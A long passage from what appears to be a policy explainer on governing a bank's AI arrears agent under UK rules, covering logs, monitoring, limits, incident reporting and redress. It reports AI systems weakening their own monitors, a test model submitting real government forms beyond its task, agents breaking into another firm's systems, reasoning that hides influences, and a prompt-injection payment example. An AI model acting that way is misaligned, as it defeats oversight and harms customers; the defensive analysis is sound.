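Suppose that six months after the arrears run, Owen complains to the bank. The agent recommended no change to his account, he kept missing payments, and he wants to know why nobody helped him. By then the bank has rewritten its policy, and the supplier has withdrawn the model. Unless the bank kept a record of the agent's inputs and actions, nobody can give him a reliable answer.

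### What to record

To reconstruct Owen's case, the bank would need at least the following:

| Record | Contents in Owen's case | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data as seen at the time | Copies of his transactions, letter, invoices and credit file | Whether anything was missing or out of date |
| Policy version | The policy in force, and the passages the search returned | Whether the agent applied the right rule |
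| Model version and settings | The exact model, the bank's instructions and the randomness setting | Which other cases ran in the same configuration |
| Tool calls | Each request, with its time, reply and any error | Whether the agent opened the letter |
| Output | The list of facts, the surplus, the recommendation and the explanation | Where the £900 became income |
| Human changes | Who reviewed the case, what they changed and why | Whether anyone had a chance to correct it |

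The record needs a saved copy of Owen's account, because a link shows the account as it is today. It should also distinguish an empty reply from a failed request.

At 5 megabytes a case, the files for the whole run would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Privacy is a bigger constraint than storage, because the files include letters about illness and debt, and data-protection law doesn't let firms keep personal data for longer than they need it. But a bank that deletes its logs after a month may lose them before anyone knows there is a problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that went undetected for 72 days. Wells Fargo told Alicia Hernandez about its calculation error three years after it had foreclosed on her.

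The bank should also keep the log where the agent can't change it. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that agents have weakened their own monitors. It recommends relying on the logs of the systems an agent acts on. If the agent's log records a new payment plan for Owen but the accounts system shows none, the bank knows something failed between the two.

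A supplier that hosts the agent may hold the only full record of the agent's steps. Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents to the UK regulators' October survey relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their most important third-party systems. Those contracts need to give the bank access to the records, including after the supplier withdraws a model.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

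Giving the agent Owen's file again may not show what it did the first time. A language model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it gives every possible continuation a probability. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "income" a 70% chance as the label for the £900 and "loan" 30%, repeated runs will produce both answers.

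Even if the bank sets the software always to choose the most probable next word, the same input can produce different answers. The supplier's computers round their calculations slightly differently depending on how many other requests they are handling, and a tiny difference can change the software's choice when two words are almost equally probable.

The information the agent receives also changes. Owen's credit file has new entries, and the policy search may rank its results in a different order. The bank can avoid much of this by replaying the saved replies to the agent's tool calls. But if the agent asks for a document it didn't request the first time, there is no saved reply.

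According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 workshop run by NIST, the US standards agency, also raised the difficulty of reproducing incidents, because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. The workshop's report stresses the importance of keeping detailed records of models, data sources and agents.

Reruns can still show how likely a mistake was. If the agent counts the loan as income in 14 of 20 reruns, other customers with similar transfers have probably had the same problem. If it never does, the original mistake may have been rare, or the bank may not have restored every detail of the original run. Either way, the bank needs the log to find out what happened in Owen's case.

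### Whether to believe the agent's reasons

A log might show that the agent fetched Owen's transactions, opened his letter, labelled the £900 as income and passed the total to the rule engine. Ordinary code writes each entry as the step happens. The language model writes the explanation, which can be plausible without describing what produced the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can be misleading too, although it looks more like a record of the cause.

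Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

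Karvonen and Marks found a similar gap in the hiring tests described earlier. Applicants' race and sex affected who got an interview, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it. A bank that looked for bias by reading its agent's explanations could therefore miss it, but testing the agent with matched pairs would reveal it.

Other evidence is more encouraging. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work through them in writing to benefit. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports that the reasoning then almost always revealed the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be more reliable for a long calculation than for a quick judgement, such as deciding that a transfer from a named man is payment for plastering.

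Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to an agent a bank might buy now, but the case for caution remains. Participants in the 2026 NIST workshop wanted firms to record more of a model's reasoning, which could help investigators find a fault, while TechRadar's article advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence.

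The bank can test a stated reason by checking the log and by rerunning the case. If the explanation cites Owen's letter but the log shows the agent never opened it, the explanation is wrong. If the agent did open the letter, the bank can run the saved file 20 times with the letter and 20 times without it. If the recommendations are the same, the letter probably had little effect, even if every explanation mentions it.

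Even a faithful explanation doesn't show that customers are getting the right outcomes. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA is concerned about firms that focus on explaining how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes.

### Watching the run

The supervisor described in an earlier section noticed that interest freezes had fallen from 20% of recommendations to 5%. Most faults affect fewer customers and barely change the overall figures.

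Suppose 35% of the 2,000 customers with irregular incomes usually get a freeze. A new version of the agent counts family loans as income, and now only 15% get one. That is 400 fewer freezes, but the share of all customers in the run who get a freeze falls only from 20% to 19%, which could easily be due to a different mix of customers this month. If the bank tracks irregular earners separately, the fault is obvious within ten minutes. By then the agent has finished about 220 of their accounts and recommended about 33 freezes, where the bank would expect about 77.

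This only works if the agent takes the accounts in random order. If it starts with the oldest debts, the first ten minutes may look unusual in every run.

The bank also has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. If it tracks four recommendations for each of 25 groups, it has 100 figures to watch. If each figure had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the figures were independent, 63% of healthy runs would trigger at least one. At 0.1% each, only about 10% would, but then the freeze rate for irregular earners would have to move by about 3.5 percentage points, or 70 customers, to trigger the alarm.

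Other signals take longer to appear, but they can reveal faults that the shares miss:

| Signal | Fault it could reveal | When it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of each recommendation, by customer group | A sudden change in how the agent treats one group | Minutes |
| Share of cases the agent or a rule escalates | Missing data, or a model that has stopped noticing distress | Minutes |
| Recommendations that staff reverse | Misread documents or the wrong policy | Hours or days |
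| Complaints | Wrong outcomes that customers notice | Weeks |
| Missed payments on new plans | Plans that customers can't afford | One to three months |

Comparing the shares with earlier runs shows only what has changed. If the agent has counted family loans as income since its first run, the shares will look stable. Wells Fargo's faulty mortgage formula was in use for years, so comparing one month with the next might have shown nothing unusual. A bank therefore needs a baseline from cases that staff decided carefully without the agent.

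If the escalation rate falls from 5% to 3% after an update, the new model may be better at reading untidy documents, or it may be missing signs of illness. Staff can find out which by reading some of the cases that the old version would have escalated. A broken data feed should raise the rate, but only if the tool reports an error. If the tool returns an empty list instead, customers will appear to have no income, and referrals to specialists will jump.

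Reversals are most useful when the bank can group them by cause. Ten reversals that all involve family loans are more worrying than ten with unrelated causes. Complaints are easier to interpret if staff record the run number and model version with each one, because they can then see that 16 apparently separate disputes came from the same morning's work.

Software can also help firms monitor more of their work. Reassured, a British life-insurance broker, previously checked 12% of its calls. It now uses AI to check all two million calls a month and flag problems for people to review, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*.

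### Limits that hold without a reviewer

Monitoring protects customers only if someone acts on it, so the bank also needs limits that apply even when nobody is monitoring the agent. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

The most basic limit is on what the agent can access. The bank can bar the agent from changing payment plans and give each copy access to only one customer's file until the case ends. If a copy goes wrong, it can't open any other customer's file.

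*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test run by Anthropic in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A bank that tests its arrears agent on copied accounts should make sure the agent can't reach the real ones, rather than rely on a written instruction alone.

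US security agencies have published voluntary practices based on the same idea. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need and expecting them to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they can also apply to firms that use such agents.

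A cap on costs protects the bank but not its customers. Suppose the bank stops the run if the agent recommends more than 10,000 interest freezes, which at £90 each would cost it £900,000 a month. The cap would limit the bank's losses if the agent recommended too many freezes, but it wouldn't help Owen, because denying him a freeze costs the bank nothing in the short run. To protect customers as well, the bank needs a minimum. For example, it could stop the run if the share of irregular earners who get a freeze falls below 30%.

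Ordinary code should apply these limits, outside the agent's control. It should also stop the run if the monitoring data stops arriving, because a broken monitor would otherwise look the same as a run with no problems.

### Releasing 500 cases a day

The bank could also cap the number of customers affected at once. Suppose the agent's outcomes for 500 accounts take effect, and the bank waits a day before releasing any more. If staff find a fault that day, it will have affected at most 500 customers instead of 40,000. At an error rate of 2%, about ten of the 500 would have the wrong outcome.

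The agent takes just over a minute for 500 accounts, but the whole run would now take 80 working days, or 16 weeks. If Owen were in the last group, his debt would accrue about £330 in interest while he waited.

The limit is 500 customers only if the bank finds the fault within a day. A fault that takes three days to find would affect 1,500 customers. One that showed up only when customers missed their first payment, after about 20 working days, would affect 10,000. A bank that releases cases in groups should therefore decide which faults it expects to find before the next group goes out.

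It could save time by doubling the group after each clean day, from 500 to 1,000, then 2,000 and so on. This would complete the run in seven days. But 16,000 outcomes would take effect on the sixth day, so a fault unnoticed until then would reach many people at once.

It may be better to let the agent finish all 40,000 recommendations in 90 minutes and then hold them for a day. Staff can use that day to compare the totals for each group with earlier runs and check a sample before any customer is affected. This would catch the sudden fall in freezes for irregular earners. The bank could then release the recommendations in groups, to limit the harm from faults that appear only after customers are affected.

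### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done, and it may leave some work half finished. If each case takes five minutes and the agent completes about 440 a minute, about 2,200 cases are in progress at any moment.

In the invented run this does little harm, because the agent only files recommendations. Suppose instead that it changes the payment plan, writes to the customer and then updates her credit file. If the bank stops it between the first two steps, she will have a new plan that nobody has told her about. The bank therefore needs code that either completes the remaining steps or cancels the earlier ones.

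Participants at the NIST workshop said that isolating one computer may not stop an agent, because agents can reach many tools and connected services. They suggested revoking the agent's credentials, which would shut it out of the bank's systems wherever it was running.

How much the bank can undo depends on what the agent has done:

| Action | What the bank can reverse | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
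| A letter | It can stop the letter before posting, or send a correction | The customer may have acted on it, for example by borrowing elsewhere |
| A credit-file entry | It can have the entry corrected | Another lender may already have refused her |
| A payment | It can easily reverse a transfer between its own accounts, but may need the recipient's cooperation to recover one sent elsewhere | The recipient may have spent the money |
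| A closed account | It may be able to reopen the account | Wages may have bounced and bills gone unpaid |

A wrong credit-file entry takes a few minutes to amend, but a customer who applied for a mortgage before it was corrected may have lost the house. The bank should set limits on an agent according to the harm its errors could cause. It might let the agent send routine reminders immediately, but delay credit-file entries for a day and require a person to approve every account closure.

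Stopping the agent also leaves customers waiting. The FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options, according to The Paypers, but the obvious one, having staff make the decisions, is slow. The team of 20 can decide 180 accounts a day without the agent, so 40,000 would take 222 working days. The bank could instead freeze interest for everyone until the agent is running again. This would cost about £120,000 a day if every account were like Owen's, but it would give the bank a reason to fix the agent quickly.

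### Continuous, conditional assurance

On 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu set out the FCA's thinking on agents in a speech at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). She called for "continuous, conditional assurance". The Paypers reports the phrase without defining it, but the natural reading is that a firm should keep gathering evidence while the agent is in use, and that the agent's permission to run should depend on that evidence.

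For the arrears agent, the bank could write the conditions of approval into code. The agent may run while the transaction data is less than a day old, the logs are working, the model is the approved version and the share of each type of recommendation is within its limits. If any condition fails, the approval lapses and the run halts until a named person has investigated. A traditional approval might remain in force until the next annual review, even if the data feed failed the morning after it was granted.

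The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale* reports that in 2025 Rusu called for continuous monitoring to detect drift, bias and emerging risks. In November 2026 the FCA added that firms must demonstrate the controls they need to manage risks "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine. For the arrears agent, a stress situation might be a sudden rise in unemployment that doubles the number of cases and means last month's shares are no longer a good guide.

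Many firms may find continuous monitoring harder than setting up initial controls. According to Legal 500, firms in the regulators' survey were more likely to have controls on data risks before deployment than to monitor and review systems afterwards.

### Reporting failures and near-misses

Rusu also said that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Legal 500 quotes her as saying "near-miss reporting for agentic AI is becoming a national security priority", and a regulatory one. Neither Legal 500 nor The Paypers gives a start date or explains how serious a near-miss must be to require reporting.

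This would be a substantial change. The UK's rules on operational incidents don't require firms to report near-misses, meaning potential incidents that they prevented, or actual ones that they contained before they reached a reporting threshold. FCA guidance explains that operational incidents can disrupt services and so harm consumers. That describes an outage well, but it fits less obviously when an agent misjudges 800 customers, because the bank's systems keep running and every customer gets an answer.

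The US agencies define an incident narrowly, as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The arrears agent finding a way to change payment plans itself would probably count as an incident. Misreading the £900 probably wouldn't, because the agent was doing the job the bank gave it, only badly. The definition of an incident also excludes actions caused by malicious text in a document, as National Law Review points out. A bank would want to record all three kinds of event, since any of them could harm customers.

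Suppose the bank stops a run after ten minutes because recommended freezes for irregular earners have fallen sharply, and no recommendation has taken effect. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that a near-miss report should cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The bank could report that the agent was meant to leave out one-off receipts but counted family loans as income. It could cite the recommendation shares and logs as evidence, and state that stopping the run contained the fault and that no customer was affected.

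Such a report could help customers of other banks that use the same model, because the FCA could warn those banks to check for family loans before their customers miss out. This is a good reason to include near-misses, since a bank that catches a fault early may know exactly what went wrong, while another bank may not catch the same fault in time.

But it would be impractical for the FCA to collect every mistake. If the agent is wrong on 2% of cases and the team checks 600 a day, reviewers who notice every error will correct about 12 a day. Reporting each one separately would make the serious faults harder to find. It would make more sense to report errors with a common cause together, once they could have affected, say, 100 customers.

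A threshold can also exclude cases that matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI argues that existing regimes don't reliably ensure that such incidents are reported or independently investigated.

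One solution is to require reports of events above a set threshold and offer a voluntary channel for less serious ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and considers mandatory and voluntary reporting, whether reporters should be anonymous, and what should happen after a report. These choices matter for banks because a bank that expects a fine for every near-miss it reports has a reason to make its alarms less sensitive.

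## Who is responsible, and how customers are put right

A report to the FCA might help other banks avoid the fault that left Owen without his interest freeze, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the mistake or refund the interest the bank should not have charged him.

### One wrong recommendation, five parties

Suppose an AI company releases a new version of its language model, which is more likely to read a transfer from a named person as income. A software vendor has built the arrears agent on that model and switches it to the new version. The bank runs the agent, a senior manager is in charge of how the bank treats customers in arrears, and a reviewer approves "no change" for Owen after 11 seconds. Each of them might have prevented the mistake:

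| Party | What it could have done | Who can hold it to account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Warned its customers that the new version reads documents differently | The vendor, under their contract |
| Software vendor | Tested the agent again before switching | The bank, under their contract |
| Bank | Tested the new version and checked a sample before release | Owen, the Financial Ombudsman Service and the FCA |
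| Senior manager | Made sure that somebody at the bank did those checks | The FCA and the bank |
| Reviewer | Opened Owen's letter | The bank and, in a serious case, the FCA |

The agent can't be liable for anything, so it isn't on the list. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one.

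Owen's contract is with the bank, so he complains to the bank. He doesn't have to find out whose software misread the £900. The Paypers reports that the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. According to Legal 500, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes the same view of businesses whose AI agents deal with customers.

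This is simple for Owen but can be hard on the bank, which may have had little control over the cause. The problem is common, because suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in the regulators' October survey, and 53% of those they rated highly material. The bank can try to recover its costs from the vendor, and the vendor from the model provider, but each contract may cap what the supplier must pay. The trade body UK Finance (2025) calls liability a key area of uncertainty, since a flaw in one agent can spread through others and make it hard to tell whose fault a loss was.

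The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval. She could fairly reply that 11 seconds wasn't enough time to read the file. The bank would have a better case against her if it had given her 12 minutes and she had skipped the letter.

### What "reasonable steps" could mean

A wrong outcome for Owen doesn't automatically make the senior manager liable. The FCA can act against her on this ground only if it proves that the bank broke a rule in her area and that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The bank may therefore owe Owen compensation even if she took those steps.

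More than one manager may be held responsible for what an agent does. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of IT or risk. If the head of collections decided to use the agent, she would probably need to show what she did about its risks, even if the technology department chose the model.

According to Mills, the Senior Managers Regime works well while people are operators, collaborators or consultants, though at the consultant level it may depend on staff effectively challenging the AI. It is harder to apply when people are approvers, and harder still when they only observe. The senior manager is still accountable when staff only observe, but she may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. She can point to her staff's decisions if they decide every arrears case, but if the agent's payment plans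 take effect automatically, she has to rely on its tests, limits and monitoring.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that managers should oversee AI in their area effectively, take reasonable steps to understand its risks, and have suitable controls and ways to escalate problems. The FCA can fine firms and ban individuals from regulated work if they break its rules.

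Some in the industry think it is too burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA considers it reasonable. PA Consulting points out that the regime has never required managers to do everything themselves, and already copes with outsourcing and complex technology. The comparison with outsourcing is useful up to a point. A manager who hires a call centre doesn't need to know how its staff think, but she can ask them why they made a decision. The call centre is also unlikely to replace all its staff overnight, whereas a model update can amount to the same thing.

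### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose two banks use the same vendor. At the first, the contract requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice of a new model and lets the bank keep the old one until it has finished testing. Staff test the update on 2,000 old cases, none of which includes a loan from a relative, and approve it. During the live run, an alarm shows that interest freezes for customers with irregular incomes have fallen sharply. Staff stop the agent, but 60 customers have already had the wrong outcome.

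At the second bank, the vendor can update the model at any time, and its notices go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The bank learns of the change four months later from a complaint. Both banks owe their customers redress, but only the second manager seems likely to have failed to take reasonable steps. The first manager might still have to explain why she didn't think of family loans, though a manager can't reasonably foresee every fault.

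The vendor could also break its contract and change the model without telling anyone. To check for this, the manager can have the agent process 50 files with known answers before every run. This would take about five minutes with copies of the agent working in parallel. If the answers differ from last month's, the run doesn't start. Even a small lender that can't negotiate its supplier's terms could do this.

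Mills accepts that managers remain accountable even for model behaviour outside their direct control. In his third recommendation, he asks the FCA to monitor how much autonomy firms give their systems and to clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps. He also wants firms to keep testing agents while they are in use, have controls that detect when a system goes outside its expected limits, and act on what they find. The FCA would then use evidence from its supervision to decide whether the rules need to change.

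The clearest failures involve managers who deploy AI tools before setting up governance. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had done this, which left them with no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged or to challenge decisions. Managers should also keep a record of their questions to staff and suppliers, and the answers, because an investigator may ask for it years later.

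### The EU and the United States

The EU's rules are more detailed. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to override their output, stop them and stay alert to automation bias. Firms that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

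The Act also divides responsibility along the supply chain. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model for credit assessment can take on the provider's duties as well as its own. It is less clear whether the arrears agent would count as high-risk, because it decides how to treat people who already owe money rather than whether to lend to them.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July and postponed them, as National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

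In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a certain score isn't enough. If an agent refused her because it didn't count her overtime, the lender has to give that reason, not a more familiar one that the language model wrote afterwards.

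The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 and 2023 that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders can't assume that its earlier statements still represent its view. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the rule and doesn't depend on that guidance.

The notice rule in Regulation B doesn't cover action that a lender takes on an account because the customer is already behind on payments, so a US bank wouldn't have to send Owen a notice if it refused to freeze his interest.

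### Why complaints find a shared fault slowly

Owen complained, but most customers in his position might not. The bank may not even send a letter when the decision is "no change", and a customer who has never seen its arrears policy doesn't know that it entitled him to a freeze. If only 16 of the 800 wronged customers complain, as in the earlier example, the bank could uphold every complaint and still leave 784 people with the wrong outcome.

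Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that UK firms already have to monitor customer outcomes and put problems right where necessary. Under the FCA's complaints rules, they should also look for causes that several complaints share, and consider whether to help affected customers who haven't complained. If many firms have made the same mistake, the FCA can require a redress scheme that covers all of them. It could use that power if several banks' agents misread family loans.

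AI might help customers find faults sooner. Mills considers a future in which customers' agents make complaints and firms' agents sort or settle them. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) adds that this would depend on reliable systems that pass difficult cases to people. If the bank's complaints agent uses the same model as its arrears agent, it could again treat the £900 as income and reject a valid complaint.

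### Putting the 800 right

The bank first has to find everyone affected. Its records show which version of the model handled each account, and in this example the bank used the faulty version for only one run. The bank then runs the saved files through a corrected version of the agent, using the data and policy from the day of the original run.

Suppose 900 recommendations change, all for customers with irregular incomes, and staff find that 760 of the original recommendations were wrong. In the other 140, the original was right and the corrected agent has made a new mistake. Staff then check the remaining 1,100 irregular earners, which takes just under two days, and find 40 more errors that both versions made. They also check 300 of the other 38,000 accounts and find no errors. There could still be up to about 380 wrong outcomes among those 38,000, so the bank should keep watching for complaints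 from these customers.

Suppose 700 of the 800 customers got too little help and 100 got too much. The bank should usually let the 100 keep the extra help until their next review. If it charged them the interest it had mistakenly frozen, they would suffer for its error, and some may have planned their spending around the freeze.

For the 700, the bank compares what happened with what should have happened. Suppose it finds the fault after six months, during which Owen paid nothing and it charged him a £12 late fee each month. With a freeze, he would have paid £80 a month. Ignoring interest on interest, the comparison looks like this:

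| | What happened | What should have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting balance | £4,800 | £4,800 |
| Interest | £540 | £0 |
| Late fees | £72 | £0 |
| Owen's payments | £0 | £480 |
| Balance after six months | £5,412 | £4,320 |

The balances differ by £1,092, but the bank owes Owen only £612 of that, for the interest and fees. He kept the other £480, which he would otherwise have paid to the bank. The bank should take the £612 off his balance and start the freeze now.

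The bank also has to correct Owen's credit file. It should remove the payments he missed after the run and any default that followed from them, and record the arrangement he should have had. A clean record would be inaccurate, because he had missed three payments before the run and the bank might have recorded the freeze as an arrangement.

Other consequences are harder to value. Suppose a lender saw the default and refused to finance a new van, so Owen spent an extra £500 on hiring one. The bank has to consider whether the lender would have refused him anyway, because an arrangement on his file might also have deterred it. The bank also has to ask Owen about the van, because its own records won't show what happened.

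Many of the 700 won't answer such a letter. The bank should therefore correct every balance and credit file without waiting for a claim, and invite customers to report any further losses. It also has to do this for anyone who has closed an account or whose debt it has sold to a collection company.

If every case were like Owen's, removing the interest and fees would cost £428,400. The bank would never have charged that money if it had followed its own policy, so removing it isn't a penalty. If the bank also pays each of the 700 customers £100 for distress, and 70 of them show further losses averaging £500, that adds £105,000. The 460 hours of checking add another £11,500 at £25 an hour. The vendor might argue that it caused only this additional £116,500, and its contract might cap its share at £50,000.

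Speed matters because money can't put right some losses, such as the home that Alicia Hernandez lost after Wells Fargo's calculation error.

### When the customer's own agent makes the mistake

Responsibility is less clear when the agent belongs to the customer. Suppose Owen lets an AI agent buy materials for his plastering work, up to £200 a month. The agent could go wrong in several ways:

- It spends £180 on the wrong plaster. Owen authorised purchases of this kind, so the bank would probably treat the payment as valid, leaving him to return the plaster or complain to the agent's provider.
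- It spends £260. Owen can say that he never agreed to this, but the bank may have seen only a correctly authenticated payment and may not know about the limit.
- Hidden text on a fake website persuades it to send £190 to a criminal. The payment is within the limit, but Owen didn't want it. Rules on payment fraud mostly assume that the criminal deceived a person.

UK banks must generally refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, so each dispute depends on what Owen's consent covered. Mills expects customers to move from approving individual payments to granting mandates that set limits, last over time and can be withdrawn. He also wants a way to verify which customer an agent acts for and what it may do. If Owen's bank could read his £200 limit, it could block the £260 payment. But a spending limit wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong plaster or paying the criminal.

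Current payment rules are poorly suited to agentic payments. They require strong customer authentication, such as a passcode combined with a fingerprint, and the law firm Pinsent Masons says these checks were designed for payments that people start themselves. The firm also considers it unclear who is liable when an agent makes an error. Payment Expert (2026) reports that in March the FCA said it would consider whether agentic payments need new or different regulation, and calls this a notable step beyond the FCA's usual position.

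For now, the FCA leaves many of the choices to firms and customers. Business Quarter reports that the FCA's consumer guidance describes approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. According to The Paypers, the FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, check what the customer has agreed to, and help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept an agent's payments at all. According to Freshfields' account of the Mills Review, a bank that can't tell who would bear a loss will probably ask the customer to confirm every step. This protects Owen but removes much of the reason for having an agent.

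GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes an early trial in which donors to Trussell, a charity that supports food banks, could discuss a donation with an AI agent and set up a Direct Debit in the same chat. Donors confirmed the payment themselves, could cancel at any time and were covered by the Direct Debit Guarantee against payment errors. GoCardless, which sells Direct Debit services, concluded that payments between bank accounts suit agents well. The trial is good evidence that the process works, but it didn't test what happens when an agent pays without asking the customer first.

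### Tools outside financial regulation

Owen might instead ask a general-purpose chatbot what to do about his debt. If it wrongly tells him to stop paying his rent rather than his credit card, he may have nobody to complain to. The FCA regulates specified activities, such as giving financial advice or arranging credit, when a business carries them out. A tool that provides only general information is usually outside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what the FCA regulates.

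About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, according to Mills. The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on such advice. The other 60% may therefore take more risk than they intend.

The FCA looks at what a product does, so a technology company can't avoid regulation by calling its product something else. A chatbot may need authorisation once it recommends a particular loan or makes a payment. Mills thinks the boundary of regulation is already under pressure when AI gives personal recommendations. Regulated firms told him that the rules prevent them from offering such personal help, while unregulated tools can influence customers in much the same way.

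Consumer law might help someone like Owen, but Mills notes the Law Commission's finding that the law's effectiveness can depend on context. The FCA has asked AI providers for clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information. These could usefully warn Owen that he has no protection, but they wouldn't provide it.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The FCA thinks its existing rules are enough, provided it is clearer how to interpret them. Jessica Rusu told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator doesn't intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to the law firm BCLP. In October 2026, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee that his priority was to make full use of the regulator's current powers, Legal 500 reports. No firm that responded to the Mills Review wanted to change how the Senior Managers Regime assigns accountability,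 though many wanted to know how to comply with it.

The main argument for this approach is that the rules concern results. They apply whether a caseworker, a formula or an agent caused the bank to fail Owen, and they don't become outdated when a new model appears. In November, Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made the related argument that people have always had to delegate to others whose aims may differ from theirs. He didn't call for new regulations.

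In January 2026, the Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on accountability for harm caused by AI and the level of assurance expected from senior managers, according to Freshfields. It also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI providers as critical third parties, which would bring them under direct oversight. Consumer groups have asked for stronger protection too. Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers answerable for AI failures.

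The FCA responded with examples of good and poor practice in October and a statement on agents in November. The examples include 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A manager can learn from these what good governance looks like, but perhaps not how much evidence is enough. For example, she still has to decide whether to accept a sample of 300 accounts with no errors when up to 400 customers in the run could have the wrong outcome.

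The FCA could give worked examples for different kinds of decision without setting one fixed threshold for errors. A single number would not suit every use, because an error rate of 1% might be tolerable for payment reminders but far too high for account closures. Clearer guidance might also encourage adoption, since firms told Mills that it would make them more confident about using autonomous systems.

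The EU's experience supports both sides. Its delay shows that detailed rules are hard to apply on time, while UK rules already cover a bank's agents. But the EU has at least written down what human oversight requires, whereas a UK manager has to work much of that out from general principles. Burges Salmon quote a speaker on agents in commerce and trading who said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones may be needed.

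Clearer interpretation of the rules can help most inside a regulated firm, where the FCA already has authority. It can help the bank's manager know what to test and make it easier for Owen to get redress. But it can't extend that authority to a chatbot that stays outside the regulatory perimeter. Rathi accepts that the perimeter may eventually have to move, but regards this as a question for society and Parliament as well as the FCA.

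Mills takes a position between the two. He finds the framework sound but recommends a review of general-purpose AI tools within three to six months of his July report, so by early January 2027. He also suggests that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers over critical suppliers and for direct powers to enforce consumer law. Another proposed power would let the FCA regulate particular activities without requiring every company involved to become a fully authorised financial firm. For example, it could set standards for chatbots that give debt advice.
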